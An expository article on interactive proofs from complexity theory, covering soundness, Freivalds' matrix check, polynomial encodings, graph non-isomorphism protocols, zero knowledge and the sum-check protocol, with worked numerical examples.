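# Interactive proofs, probabilistically checkable proofs and spot-checking by weak verifiers

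## What a prover, a verifier and a proof are

Interactive proofs and probabilistically checkable proofs are methods from complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They allow someone with little computing power to check the claims of someone with far more, without having to trust them. Two 1985 papers introduced the idea, one by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, the other by László Babai. Until then, a proof was a fixed text that a reader could check line by line. With the newer kinds, the reader picks questions at random and accepts a tiny risk of error in order to check claims whose line-by-line proofs would be too long for anyone to read.

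*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023), a book-length survey, motivates the subject with the example of a business that stores its data with a cloud provider. The business asks the provider to run a program on the data and gets back an answer that it does not have the resources to recompute. The provider may have lost some of the data, a chip may have failed, or the provider may be lying. The business wants a guarantee that holds in all of these cases, without having to know which one it faces.

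### Completeness and soundness

The *prover* makes a claim, and the *verifier* decides whether to accept it. The prover may be powerful and may lie, while the verifier is honest but limited. The claim is either true or false, for example "this program outputs 7 on this data".

A useful protocol has two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier, always or with high probability. *Soundness* means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small stated probability. The *soundness error* is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, over all false claims and all ways of cheating. Soundness is *statistical* if it holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, and *computational* if it holds only against provers too weak to break some piece of cryptography.

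The probability in these definitions comes from the verifier's own coin tosses, not from averaging over provers or claims, so the soundness bound holds for any false claim and any prover strategy. The soundness error is not the chance that an accepted claim is false. If a prover submits a million false claims to a verifier with a soundness error of one in a thousand, the verifier will accept up to about a thousand of them, and every claim it accepts will be false.

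The standard definition allows a soundness error of up to 1/3 because repetition can shrink it. If an honest prover always succeeds, the verifier can run the protocol k times with fresh coin tosses and reject if any run fails. A cheating prover who survives one run with probability 1/2 survives twenty with probability 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. If honest provers sometimes fail too, the verifier goes by the majority of the runs instead. If each run errs with probability 1/3, the majority of three runs is wrong about 26% of the time, and this error falls exponentially as the number of runs grows.

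### Claims with short certificates

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if, on inputs of length n, it takes fewer steps than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Complexity theorists treat polynomial time as "feasible", though this is a very rough approximation, since n¹⁰ is also polynomial. The verifier in the classic theorems is usually a polynomial-time algorithm that can toss coins.

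The simplest proof system uses no randomness. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. One example is deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The certificate is the colouring, and the verifier checks that the countries on either side of each border have different colours. Soundness is perfect because a map that needs four colours has no valid certificate. The definition does not require certificates for "no" answers, and nobody knows a form of short certificate that works for every map that cannot be coloured with three colours.

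Two larger classes describe what the stronger protocols can check. *PSPACE* contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. *NEXP* contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length, which an algorithm can check in exponential time. NP lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside NEXP. Back-and-forth questioning lets a polynomial-time verifier check claims that seem to lie well outside NP.

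Nobody has proved that finding a certificate is ever substantially harder than checking one, which is the P versus NP question. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post of 24 November, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture under which some NP problems take exponential time to solve. He then raised it by a point after a related proof that an algebraic counterpart of P differs from the counterpart of NP. So the gap in difficulty between finding and checking is probably real, but it may be smaller than textbooks used to assume.

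An *oracle* is a function that an algorithm can question but whose inner workings it cannot see. Examples include a database behind a search box and a human judge who answers "good" or "bad". Theorists count each question, or *query*, as a single step, however much work it takes to answer.

### What randomness buys

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple check that shows the value of coin tosses. A prover gives the verifier a matrix C and claims that it is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier picks a vector r of random zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Cr. If C is AB, the two always match.

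Let A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The true product is [[19,22],[43,50]], but the prover claims 51 for the last entry. The verifier has four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | passes |
| (1,0) | (19,43) | (19,43) | passes |
| (0,1) | (22,50) | (22,51) | caught |
| (1,1) | (41,93) | (41,94) | caught |

Half of the vectors reveal the error, and the share is never lower for larger matrices or other errors. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry w. With every other coordinate of r fixed, setting the coordinate that multiplies w to 0 or to 1 gives two results for w's row that differ by exactly w. At most one of them can be zero, so at least one of the two choices reveals the error.

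This reasoning holds only if C is fixed before the verifier draws r. A prover who knew that r would be (1,0) could put anything in the second column of C. For this reason, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the check to matrix products from a language model, fixes all three matrices before the review begins and draws a new vector for each round.

Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² steps, while the schoolbook method of computing AB takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million steps per round compared with a billion. Twenty rounds take 60 million steps and reduce the soundness error to less than one in a million.

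Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap but do not close it. OpenAI has found a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, which Shpilka (2026) explains in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. A later OpenAI proof shows that the exponent cannot go lower. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the auditing site Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt that proof and ran it through two separate proof checkers.

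A verifier without coins cannot do as well as Freivalds's on matrices of real numbers. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, proved that any deterministic check that is right on every input takes essentially as much arithmetic as multiplying from scratch. The coin tosses therefore lower the exponent from 2.25 to 2, but introduce a small chance of error.

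The saving depends on the task. *Maverick* (2026), a system for verifying the computations of language models, encounters the case of multiplying a matrix by a single vector. Both the multiplication and Freivalds' check of it take about n² steps, so the verifier might as well do the multiplication itself.

### The arithmetic of spot-checking

A more obvious way to use randomness is to check a few places at random for mistakes. Suppose the prover writes out a computation as a long list of steps, and the verifier can tell whether any single step is right. If a fraction e of the steps is wrong, one random check misses with probability 1 − e, and t independent checks all miss with probability (1 − e)^t.

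With e = 1%, 99% confidence requires 0.99^t to be at most 0.01, and the smallest such t is 459. This number does not depend on the length of the computation, just as the sample size a poll needs does not depend on the size of a large population. The verifier needs 459 checks whether the computation has ten thousand steps or a billion.

The trouble starts when errors are rare:

| Share of steps that are wrong | Looks needed for 99% confidence | Chance that 459 looks find an error |
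|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 459 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 37% |
| one in a million | about 4.6 million | 0.05% |

If the list has a million steps and one is wrong, the last row gives more looks than there are steps, because independent looks sometimes land on the same step twice. Reading every step would take less work. A dishonest prover needs only one wrong step, since a single false line can lead to a false conclusion and a single altered figure can change a program's output. Plain spot-checking therefore works only against careless provers, who make many mistakes.

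Freivalds' check avoids this weakness. Take n = 1,000 again and suppose one of the million entries of C is wrong. To check an entry directly, the verifier multiplies a row of A by a column of B, which takes about 1,000 steps. In 3 million steps it can check 3,000 entries, so it has a 0.3% chance of finding the wrong one. One round of Freivalds' check takes the same number of steps and detects the error at least half the time. This is because the verifier checks random sums of the entries in each row of C, and a wrong entry makes half of the possible sums for its row wrong.

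Most of the protocols that follow make a single error show up in many places, so that a few random checks will find it. In some, the prover rewrites the whole proof in a form where no error can be confined to one place.

### Polynomials over a finite field

The usual tool for spreading errors is a polynomial over a *finite field*, a finite number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The simplest kind consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, where every result is replaced by its remainder on division by p. Modulo 11, for instance, 7 + 8 is 4, and 3 × 4 is 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4. Numbers in a finite field never grow long, and the verifier can draw one uniformly at random, which is impossible with the ordinary integers.

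The field relies heavily on the fact that two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d that is zero wherever they agree. Each point a where the difference is zero contributes a factor (x − a), and the difference can have at most d such factors. The modulus must be prime for this argument to hold. Modulo 8, for example, x² − 1 has degree 2 but is zero at 1, 3, 5 and 7.

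Thaler gives a small example of how this spreads an error. Take the lists (2,1,1) and (2,1,0), which differ in one place out of three. Read each as the coefficients of a polynomial, 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, and write out all the values modulo 11:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + x + x² | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
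| 2 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows now differ in ten of eleven places, so comparing them at one random place will probably reveal the difference. Coding theorists call this the Reed–Solomon encoding.

Suppose two people in different cities want to know whether their copies of a million-character file are identical. Without randomness, one of them has to send the equivalent of the whole file, about 7 million bits if there are 128 possible characters. With randomness, they treat each file as a polynomial of degree 999,999 modulo a prime just above 10¹². One of them sends a randomly chosen point and their polynomial's value there, 80 bits in all. If the files differ, even in one character, the two polynomials' values at that point match with probability below one in a million. Each person computes only one entry of the encoding, which would have a trillion entries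 if written out.

Many protocols use polynomials in several variables and rely on the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma*, which extends the corresponding fact about polynomials in one variable. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any one term, so 7x²y + 6y⁴ has total degree 4. The lemma states that a nonzero polynomial of total degree d is zero with probability at most d/|S| at a point whose coordinates are chosen independently and uniformly from a set S of field elements, where |S| is the size of the set. Two different polynomials of total degree at most d therefore agree on at most a fraction d/p of all points modulo p. This bound does not depend on the number of variables, though the number of points where the polynomials agree can be much larger than d. For example, modulo 11 the polynomial xy, of degree 2, is zero at 21 of the 121 points, or about 17%, just under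 the lemma's bound of 2/11, or about 18%.

Freivalds' check is the case d = 1. Each entry of (AB − C)r is a polynomial of degree 1 in the coordinates of r, or the zero polynomial if that row of C is correct. Drawing the coordinates from {0, 1} gives the error of 1/2, and drawing them from the whole field, as *Maverick* does, reduces it to 1/p. For a prime p near 2⁶¹, one round with coordinates from the whole field is as reliable as 61 rounds with zeros and ones. Thaler describes a variant that draws one random number x and sets r = (1, x, x², …), which makes each entry a polynomial in x alone and raises the error from 1/p to (n − 1)/p.

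## Proving that two graphs differ

A *graph* consists of points, called vertices, and edges, which each join two vertices. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can give such a renaming, which the verifier checks edge by edge, so the problem is in NP. It is less clear how to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic. The obvious proof rules out every renaming, and graphs with 20 vertices have 20! of them, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

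Many pairs of graphs can be told apart by a simple feature, such as the number of edges. A more thorough method colours each vertex by its number of neighbours, then repeatedly refines the colours according to the neighbours' colours until nothing changes. This method can't distinguish a hexagon from a pair of separate triangles, because both graphs have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours and so gets the same colour. Looking for triangles distinguishes these two graphs, but nobody knows a list of easily checked features that separates every pair of different graphs. Stronger versions of the colouring method look at several vertices at once, but Cai, Fürer and Immerman constructed pairs of different graphs for which the number of vertices examined together has to grow in proportion to the size of the graph, as Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) recount in *Deterministic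 n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*.

### A test with a hidden coin

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson first presented in 1986, gave a way to check the claim without any such list. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, G₀ or G₁, renames its vertices at random, and sends the resulting graph H to the prover. The prover has to say which graph H came from, and the verifier accepts if the answer is correct.

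Let G₀ be the hexagon 1–2–3–4–5–6–1 and G₁ the two triangles 1–2–3–1 and 4–5–6–4. Suppose H has the edges 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5 and 5–1. The prover starts at vertex 1, follows the edges, and visits all six vertices before returning, so H must be a renamed hexagon. In a renamed copy of G₁, the walk would have returned after three steps. Renaming never turns a hexagon into two triangles, so an honest prover is always right. For larger graphs, the prover may have to try every renaming, but the verifier still only has to shuffle labels and compare two bits.

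Now suppose that the claim is false because G₁ is another hexagon, 1–3–5–2–4–6–1. Six labelled vertices can form 60 different hexagons, and exactly 12 of the 720 renamings produce each one, whichever graph the verifier starts from. H is therefore equally likely to be any of the 60, whatever the coin showed, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess and is right half the time. Twenty rounds reduce the soundness error to about one in a million. The verifier can send all twenty graphs at once, so the whole proof takes two messages.

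A wrong answer does not prove that the graphs are isomorphic, since the prover may be incompetent. An honest prover must be able to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic and must also carry out the protocol correctly. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this protocol and others to test language-model agents as provers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 21 of the paper's 40 multi-round cases. About 44% of its failed runs involved mistakes in following the protocol or using its tools.

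### Why the verifier needs both coins and questions

In the mid-1980s nobody knew of a short certificate that two graphs differ, and Shu and colleagues still list whether one exists as an open question. The protocol does not need one because the verifier tosses a coin to create the question the prover must answer. If the coin always showed heads, a cheating prover could pass by always answering "heads".

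The same weakness affects every protocol with a deterministic verifier. A prover who knows the verifier's program can work out each question in advance and write down the entire conversation. This transcript has polynomial length because the verifier runs in polynomial time. The verifier can check alone that each question is the one it would have asked and that the conversation ends in acceptance. The transcript is therefore an ordinary certificate, so interaction without randomness cannot prove anything outside NP.

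Randomness does not take interactive proofs beyond NP if the verifier must never accept a false claim. Any accepting conversation, written out with the coin tosses, is then a certificate. It can be checked without knowing whether the tosses were random, because no tosses would have led the verifier to accept a false claim. Goldreich and colleagues point out that their protocol's small soundness error is therefore unavoidable unless graph non-isomorphism is in NP.

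In Freivalds' check, the verifier doesn't need to question the prover because it already has the claimed matrix to test. A prover of non-isomorphism has no comparable text to hand over, so it gives evidence by identifying which of the two graphs the verifier has just shuffled.

### The two papers of 1985

The idea of a hidden coin came from the 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. The full version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), applies it to the claim that a number y is not a square modulo x. The verifier picks a random z that has no common factor with x and sends either z² or yz², reduced modulo x. The prover has to say which kind of number it received.

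When x = 15, z² is either 1 or 4 modulo 15. If y is 2, which is not a square modulo 15, then yz² is 2 or 8, so the prover can always tell z² from yz². If y is 4, which is a square, then yz² is also 1 or 4, with the same probabilities as z², so the prover has to guess.

This claim already had a short certificate, the factors of x. Given that 15 = 3 × 5, the verifier only has to check that 2 is not a square modulo 3. The example therefore showed how an interactive proof could work, but not that interaction could do more than a certificate. Goldwasser and colleagues credit Babai and Szemerédi, who studied groups of matrices, with the first problems that had interactive proofs but no known short certificates. Graph non-isomorphism became the better-known example of such a problem.

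Babai's 1985 paper introduced a more restricted verifier, called Arthur, who faces a prover called Merlin. Arthur can only send random strings, and Merlin sees every coin toss. These are called *public coins*, while the hidden tosses of the other model are called *private coins*. Goldwasser and colleagues considered both definitions useful because private coins make protocols easier to design and public coins make theorems about complexity classes easier to prove.

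### Proving that a set is large

The graph protocol fails if the coin flip is public, because the prover can repeat the result. But Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that every problem with an interactive proof also has one that uses public coins. The conversion adds at most two messages. It relies on a protocol for proving that a set is large, which can be illustrated with graph non-isomorphism.

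The prover and verifier consider all the graphs they can get by renaming the vertices of G₀ or G₁. Simply counting these graphs would not work, because a symmetrical graph has fewer distinct renamed versions. They therefore count pairs, each made up of one such graph and one of its symmetries, meaning a renaming that leaves all of its edges in place. For the hexagon and the two triangles the counts are:

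| Graph | Distinct renamed versions | Symmetries of each | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 60 | 12 | 720 |
| Two triangles | 10 | 72 | 720 |

Every graph with n vertices gives n! pairs of a relabelled version and a symmetry of that version, because a graph with more symmetries has proportionally fewer distinct versions. For six vertices, the set of all pairs from G₀ and G₁ has 2 × 720 = 1,440 members if the graphs differ, but only 720 if they are isomorphic, because both then produce the same pairs. Proving that the graphs differ therefore amounts to proving that the set has the larger size.

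The set soon becomes too large to list as n grows, so the verifier estimates its size by random hashing. It treats each pair as a string of bits and draws a random function h that maps the string to 12 bits. Each output bit is the parity of a random selection of the input bits, with one more coin toss deciding whether to flip it. The verifier gives the prover h and asks for a member of the set that h maps to twelve zeros. The prover replies with a pair and a renaming that shows how the pair's graph arises from G₀ or G₁. The verifier can check all of this quickly. UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025), course notes on complexity theory, explains that the general method needs such proofs of membership.

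There are 4,096 possible outputs, so any one member maps to twelve zeros with probability 1/4,096. If the set has 720 members, the chance that at least one of them does is at most 720/4,096, or 17.6%. If it has 1,440 members, adding up their chances gives 35.2%, but this counts outcomes where several members map to twelve zeros more than once. Any two members both do so with probability 1/4,096², which sums to 6.2% over all pairs. Subtracting this from 35.2% shows that the chance of at least one member mapping to twelve zeros is at least 29%.

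The prover sees all of the verifier's coins, but it cannot add members to the set, so it can succeed only if h sends a real member to the target. If the verifier runs the test 1,000 times and accepts when the prover succeeds at least 230 times, the probability of error is below one in ten thousand, whether the claim is true or false. The test with the hidden coin is much more efficient, since it takes twenty rounds to get the probability of error below one in a million and never rejects an honest prover.

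For other protocols, Goldwasser and Sipser apply the same idea to the verifier's coin tosses. The set of coin sequences that lead the original verifier to accept is large if the claim is true and small if it is false, whatever the prover does. The prover can demonstrate the size of this set one message at a time, without the verifier hiding anything.

Babai and Moran (1988), in *Arthur-Merlin Games*, proved that any interactive proof with public coins and a fixed number of messages can be reduced to two messages, a random string from the verifier and a reply from the prover. (If the number of messages may grow with the input, interactive proofs can reach all of PSPACE, by the method in the next section.) The two-message form brings non-isomorphism very close to having short certificates. Goldreich and colleagues explain why, using an observation of Sipser's. Repeating the protocol enough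 times makes its error probability on any one pair of graphs smaller than one divided by the number of pairs of that size. The probability that a random coin sequence gives a wrong result for at least one pair is then less than one, so some sequence gives the right result for every pair. A verifier who had that sequence could do without coins, and the prover's reply to it would be a short certificate. The argument proves that such a sequence exists for each size of graph, but does not give an efficient way to find one.

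### Zero knowledge

A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true, even if the verifier departs from the protocol to extract more. Goldreich and colleagues give such a proof that two graphs *are* isomorphic, which does not reveal the renaming. The prover sends a randomly renamed copy H of G₁. The verifier tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁ and asks for a renaming that turns the chosen graph into H. A prover who knows how to turn G₀ into G₁ can always answer. If the graphs differ, H matches at most one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time. The verifier learns nothing more because a program called a *simulator* can produce the same conversations without the renaming between G₀ and G₁. The simulator guesses at random which graph the verifier will choose and sends a randomly renamed copy of that graph as H. If the guess is right,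 it can answer and keeps the exchange; otherwise it discards the exchange and tries again. H looks the same whichever graph it came from, so even a cheating verifier's choice matches the guess half the time, and each round takes two attempts on average. The exchanges it keeps have exactly the same probabilities as real conversations with the prover. The verifier could therefore run the simulator alone and work out anything it could work out from a real conversation.

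The simple protocol for non-isomorphism is probably not zero-knowledge. A dishonest verifier could send a third graph and learn from the prover's answer which of the two original graphs it matches. Goldreich and colleagues also give a zero-knowledge version and show that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists.

### How hard graph isomorphism is

The protocol also provides evidence that graph isomorphism is not *NP-complete*, or among the hardest problems in NP. Every problem in NP translates into any NP-complete one. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every "no" answer to an NP problem would translate into a claim that two graphs differ, and would therefore have a two-message interactive proof. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos had shown that this would collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes above NP, to its second level, so that higher levels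 would contain no additional problems. NP covers questions of the form "is there a move that wins?", the second level covers "is there a move that wins against every reply?", and each further level adds another turn. Most theorists expect every level to contain problems that the level below does not, so they consider it unlikely that graph isomorphism is NP-complete.

Fast algorithms also suggest that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. From 1983, the best bound on the running time for graphs with n vertices was exponential in about the square root of n log n. In 2015 Babai announced an algorithm whose running time is *quasipolynomial*, meaning that the exponent of n grows only like a power of log n. Nautilus reported in *Graph Isomorphism Vanquished Again* that Harald Helfgott found an error in the analysis and confirmed Babai's repair in January 2017. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete,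 every problem in NP would have a quasipolynomial algorithm too.

In November 2026 Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz proved that a deterministic algorithm can decide isomorphism of n-vertex graphs in n^O(log n) steps. Du had stated the same bound earlier, but they found an infinite family of graphs on which one of Du's tests fails. The best explicit bound until then was n^O((log n)²). With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constants set to 1, the bound for 1,000 vertices falls from about 10²⁹⁸ steps to about 10³⁰. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, which would let the verifier compare the graphs without a prover.

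## Counting satisfying assignments: the sum-check protocol

A *Boolean formula* combines variables that are either true or false using "and", "or" and "not". A *satisfying assignment* is a choice of values that makes the whole formula true. A prover can show that a formula has at least four satisfying assignments by listing four, but to show that it has exactly four, the prover must also rule out all the other assignments. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰. Even proving that a formula has no satisfying assignments is hard. For example, one can write the rules for colouring a map with three colours as a formula that has no satisfying assignment exactly when three colours are too few.

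Until late 1989, few theorists expected interactive proofs to handle such claims. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that theorists knew of protocols for some special problems, such as graph non-isomorphism, but generally believed that interactive proofs could do little more than NP certificates. That paper introduced the method now called the *sum-check protocol* and used it to check the permanent of a matrix. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, soon adapted the method to counting satisfying assignments.

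### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The prover and verifier first rewrite the formula as a polynomial, a step called *arithmetisation*. They write 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0 only if a and b are both 0. Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)". It becomes

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂))(1 − x₁(1 − x₃)).

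When all three variables are 0 or 1, g is 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. The sum of g over the eight assignments is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, which here is 4. If x₁ is false, x₂ must be true and x₃ can be anything, which gives two assignments. If x₁ is true, x₃ must be true and x₂ can be anything, which gives two more.

Unlike the formula, g also has values at points such as (5, 7, 2), whose coordinates are not all truth values. The protocol relies on these extra points because two different low-degree polynomials differ at almost every point of a large field, whereas two formulas may differ on only one assignment out of 2¹⁰⁰.

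All arithmetic is modulo a prime, which must be larger than the number of assignments so that different counts stay different. The example uses 101.

### Removing one variable per round

The prover claims that the count is 4. In the first round, it replaces x₁ with an unknown X and sums g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. It sends the result, (1 + X)(2 − X) = 2 + X − X², to the verifier. The verifier checks that the degree is at most 2, the highest power of x₁ in g, and that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed count. Both values are 2, so the check succeeds.

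The verifier cannot yet tell whether this polynomial is the right one, so it tests the polynomial at a random point. Suppose it draws 5 from the numbers 0 to 100. The prover's polynomial equals −18 at 5, so the prover must now show that g(5, x₂, x₃) adds up to −18 over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. This is the same kind of claim as before, with one fewer variable.

In the second round the prover sends 12Y − 15. Its values at 0 and 1 are −15 and −3, which add up to −18 as required. The verifier draws 7, where the polynomial is 69. In the third round the prover sends 92 − 115Z, whose values 92 and −23 add up to 69. The verifier draws 2, where the polynomial is −138. No variables remain, so the verifier can evaluate g(5, 7, 2) by itself. The two factors are −23 and 6, their product is −138, and the verifier accepts. (Modulo 101, −138 is the same as 64, but the unreduced numbers are easier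 to follow.)

Now suppose that the prover claims a count of 5. It cannot send the true polynomial, whose values add up to 4, so it sends 2 + 3X − 2X² instead. With the same challenges, the conversation could go like this:

| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Its values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | True value | Prover's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X − X² | 2 + 3X − 2X² | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 | −18 | −33 |
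| 2 | 12Y − 15 | −3Y − 15 | −15 − 18 = −33 | 7 | 69 | −36 |
| 3 | 92 − 115Z | 92 − 220Z | 92 − 128 = −36 | 2 | −138 | −348 |

The prover passes each round's check only by making another false claim. At the end it is committed to g(5, 7, 2) = −348, which is 56 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(5, 7, 2) itself and rejects because it gets 64.

The prover could have escaped detection by luck, because its first polynomial agrees with the true one at 0 and at 2. If the verifier had drawn either number, the remaining claim would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. In each later round, only the challenge 0 would have made the remaining claim true. The prover therefore escapes detection with probability 1 − (99/101)(100/101)², or 3.91%.

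### The error bound

The same reasoning works for any cheating prover. As long as the current claim is false, the true polynomial fails the check, so the prover must send a different one to pass. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, so a random challenge makes the next claim true with probability at most d/p, where p is the size of the field. Over all rounds, the soundness error is at most the sum of the degrees divided by p. The degrees in the example are 2, 1 and 1, so the bound is 4/101, or about 3.96%.

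Wu's lecture notes *The sum-check protocol* give a simpler but looser bound, the number of variables times the total degree, divided by the field size. Here that bound is 12/101. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checked mathematics, contains a soundness proof for the protocol. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on that proof and adds a conventional proof for the version with a separate degree limit for each variable.

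The bound depends on the degree check. Without it, the prover could add 1 − X¹⁰⁰ to the true first polynomial. Modulo 101, this term is 1 at X = 0 and 0 everywhere else, so the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5, and the false polynomial would agree with the true one at 100 of the 101 possible challenges. The prover must also send each polynomial before it learns the challenge. If it knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 25 + 57X − X², which gives a total of 5 modulo 101 but agrees with the true polynomial at 5. Once the prover has sent its polynomial, the verifier can reveal the challenge, so the protocol uses only public coins.

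A larger example is a formula with 100 variables that joins 400 clauses by "and". Each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The degrees add up to at most 1,200. With a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, the soundness error is below 10⁻²⁷. The prover sends at most 1,300 coefficients over 100 rounds, and the verifier evaluates the formula's polynomial only once.

The number of rounds grows with the number of variables, and theorists doubt that anyone can avoid this. By a theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if a fixed number of rounds were enough for all claims about the number of satisfying assignments. The same theorem makes it unlikely that graph isomorphism is NP-complete.

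### The original protocol for permanents

The permanent of a square matrix is the determinant with every minus sign in its expansion changed to a plus. For [[a, b], [c, d]] it is ad + bc. A matrix can record which workers can do which jobs, with a row for each worker, a column for each job, and an entry of 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. Its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

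To check the permanent of an n × n matrix, the verifier asks for the permanents of the n smaller matrices left after deleting the first row and one column. A simple formula combines these into the permanent of the whole matrix. If the original claim is false but the answers fit the formula, at least one answer must be wrong, and the verifier does not know which. Checking every answer the same way would eventually lead to n! claims.

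Lund and colleagues avoid this by merging two claims into one. Suppose the prover claims that matrices C and D have permanents c and d. The verifier asks for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. It checks that the polynomial is c at x = 0 and d at x = 1, then picks a random number a and keeps only the claim about C + a(D − C). If either old claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. Repeating this leaves a single smaller matrix, and the process continues to a 1 × 1 matrix, which the verifier can read. The soundness error is below n³/p, with p larger than n!, so for n = 10 it is less than 0.03%.

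Valiant had shown that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, and Toda had shown that such counting is enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. So a protocol for the permanent gives all of these problems interactive proofs. The honest prover only has to compute permanents, so the protocol can also test an untrusted program for computing them. The verifier uses the program as the prover, and either confirms its answer with high confidence or discovers that it is wrong on some matrix.

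### Formulas with alternating quantifiers

Babai recounts in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that the permanent protocol was announced by e-mail on 13 December 1989. On 26 December Adi Shamir sent a message with the subject line "IP=PSPACE", where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

Shamir extended the method to *quantified* formulas, which put "there is" or "for every" before each variable. One example is "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ that makes (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) true". This formula is true because setting x₁ and x₃ to true works for either value of x₂. Deciding whether quantified formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, meaning every problem in PSPACE translates into it.

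Quantifiers can also be written as arithmetic. If P is the polynomial for the rest of the formula, "for every x" becomes P(0)P(1), and "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)). Unlike a sum, both expressions multiply two copies of P, so each quantifier can double the degree in the remaining variables. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, calculates that with n quantifiers and m three-variable clauses, the degree can reach 2ⁿ × 3m. For n = 100, the prover's first message would then be too long for the verifier to read.

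The remedy uses the fact that 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself doesn't change a polynomial's value when the variables are 0 or 1, and only those values matter for the truth of the formula. For example, x⁵y⁴ + x⁶ + x⁷y becomes 2xy + x. If the prover and verifier reduce every remaining variable this way after each quantifier, the degrees stay small.

The reduced and unreduced polynomials differ at other points, so the verifier needs an extra round to move from a claim about one to a claim about the other. In the example, g agrees on zeros and ones with (1 − x₁)x₂ + x₁x₃, which contains no squares. Applying "there is an x₃" to this polynomial produces a polynomial q with degree 2 in both x₁ and x₂. Reducing q gives x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which represents "x₁ or x₂".

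Suppose the prover claims that the reduced polynomial is −11 at (3, 7). The verifier asks for q with x₁ fixed at 3, and the prover sends 3 + 2Y − 4Y². This quadratic is 3 at Y = 0 and 1 at Y = 1, so it reduces to the line through those values, 3 − 2Y, which is −11 at Y = 7, as claimed. The verifier then draws a new value for x₂, say 4. The quadratic is −53 there, so the next claim is that q(3, 4) = −53. If the old claim was false, the prover had to send a wrong quadratic to pass this check, and a wrong quadratic agrees with the right one on at most two points.

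Katz's version takes one round for each quantifier and each reduction. With n = 100 variables and m = 400 clauses, it takes 5,150 rounds. The soundness error is at most (3mn + n²)/p, or 130,000/p, which is less than one in ten trillion for a prime p near 2⁶¹.

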